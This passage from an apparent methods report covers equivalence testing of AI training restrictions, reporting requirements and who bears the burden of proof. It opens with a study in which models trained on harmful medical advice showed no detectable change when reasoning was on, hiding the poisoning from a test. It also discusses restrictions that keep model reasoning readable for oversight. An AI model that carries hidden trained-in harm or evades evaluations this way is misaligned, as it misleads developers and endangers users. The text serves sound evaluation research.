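Kaplan then trained copies of one model on medical advice, replacing a growing share of the correct answers with harmful ones. When the copies reasoned before answering, the test detected no change, even in the copy trained on 75% harmful advice. With reasoning switched off, that copy gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice. A developer who had tested only with reasoning on would have reported no change, with a narrow interval to support it.

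The same checks can make a finding of "no effect" convincing. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guesses, and an equivalence test limited any advantage over guessing to less than 0.15 percentage points. To check that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the ability, Ferrara repeated it on a model trained to report such changes. That model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

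Comparing a trained model with itself doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. A developer testing a restriction should also train two unrestricted models with different seeds and compare them as if one were restricted. If such comparisons often fail the non-inferiority test, the experiment is too small for its margin.

### What a report should include

Singh proposes five requirements for compression claims. Developers should declare a margin, run a paired equivalence test, report disagreements as well as the average difference, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the result for every item. A claim about a training restriction needs some additions, because it involves training runs and long tasks. At a minimum, the developer should report:

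1. What the restriction forbids, at which stage of training it applied, and how the comparison model's training differed.
2. The margin as a loss of horizon or an error ratio, the reason for choosing it, and evidence that the choice came before the results.
3. The number of models trained with each recipe, their seeds, and any runs left out.
4. The number of tasks, their lengths in steps, and the unrestricted agent's success rate at each length.
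5. The number of attempts per task, the step limit, the version of the grader, and the rules for rerunning attempts and for stopping early.
6. The total number of failures, the error ratio with its 90% interval for short and long tasks separately, and the verdict, even if it is "inconclusive".
7. How many tasks only one of the agents passed, in each direction, and the same counts for two runs of one agent.
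8. The results of the self-comparison and the planted-loss test.
9. The outcome of every trajectory, labelled by task, model and attempt.

The last item takes almost no effort, but it has to include labels that link the two agents' results. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claimed from three runs that two conditions were equivalent within five points. It called the claim only suggestive because it had not linked its 5,000 individual results across conditions, so it could not use them for a stronger paired test.

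### Who should have to prove it?

The choice of test also determines whether an inconclusive result counts for or against a restriction. The result counts against the restriction if supporters have to show that it barely reduces reliability, but in its favour if opponents have to show that it reduces reliability substantially.

With 100 ten-step tasks per model, a test has only about a 12% chance of showing that a harmless restriction shortens the horizon by less than 20%. A developer who requires that evidence before adopting a safety measure would usually reject a harmless one. If the developer instead keeps any restriction unless the test detects harm, they would keep one that raises the error rate by half 84% of the time.

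The case for putting the burden of proof on supporters of a restriction is that they are proposing a change that could make agents less reliable, and they often claim that the loss is negligible. An undetected loss affects everyone who uses the model for long tasks. It may also lead developers to abandon the restriction after they have built other safety measures around it. Requiring proof gives supporters a reason to run large tests, whereas accepting "no significant difference" favors small tests because they are less likely to detect a loss.

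Proof can be expensive, though. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tried to show that a safeguard for agents lowered performance by less than ten points. It had only 15 tasks, and four of its six variants failed because their intervals were too wide. Two variants of the same configuration moved the score by 13 points in opposite directions. The researchers estimate they would need ten to a hundred times as many tasks. At PaperBench's $466 per trajectory, showing that a restriction shortens the horizon by less than 10% would cost about $2.6 million before any training. An outside safety group could rarely afford that, so a strict requirement for such proof would favour whatever a developer already does.

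The argument for making opponents prove that a restriction hurts performance depends on the harm the restriction is meant to prevent. If a rule keeps a model's reasoning readable and dropping it would make dangerous behaviour harder to notice, an unproven loss of a few points is a weak reason to drop it. A developer can lift the restriction later if it turns out to hurt performance too much, but may be unable to undo the harm from an incident it would have prevented. The argument is weaker when the restriction's safety benefit is also untested, because the developer would be accepting an unknown loss of performance for an unknown benefit.

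Developers can abuse both rules because they usually design and pay for the test. After running a small experiment, a company that wants to drop a restriction can point out that nobody has shown the reliability loss to be small, and one that wants credit for safety can announce that it found no significant loss.

It therefore makes sense to separate claims about a restriction's effect from the decision whether to keep it. Anyone who says that a restriction costs almost nothing should have to show that any loss is within a set margin, and anyone who says that it does too much harm should have to show a loss above that margin. The developer and the people responsible for safety should agree beforehand on the margin, the testing budget and what to do if the result is inconclusive. If there is strong evidence that a restriction improves safety, a sensible default is to keep it while testing continues,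 provided that the tests have already ruled out a severe loss. Ruling out a halving of the horizon takes only about 65 trajectories per agent.
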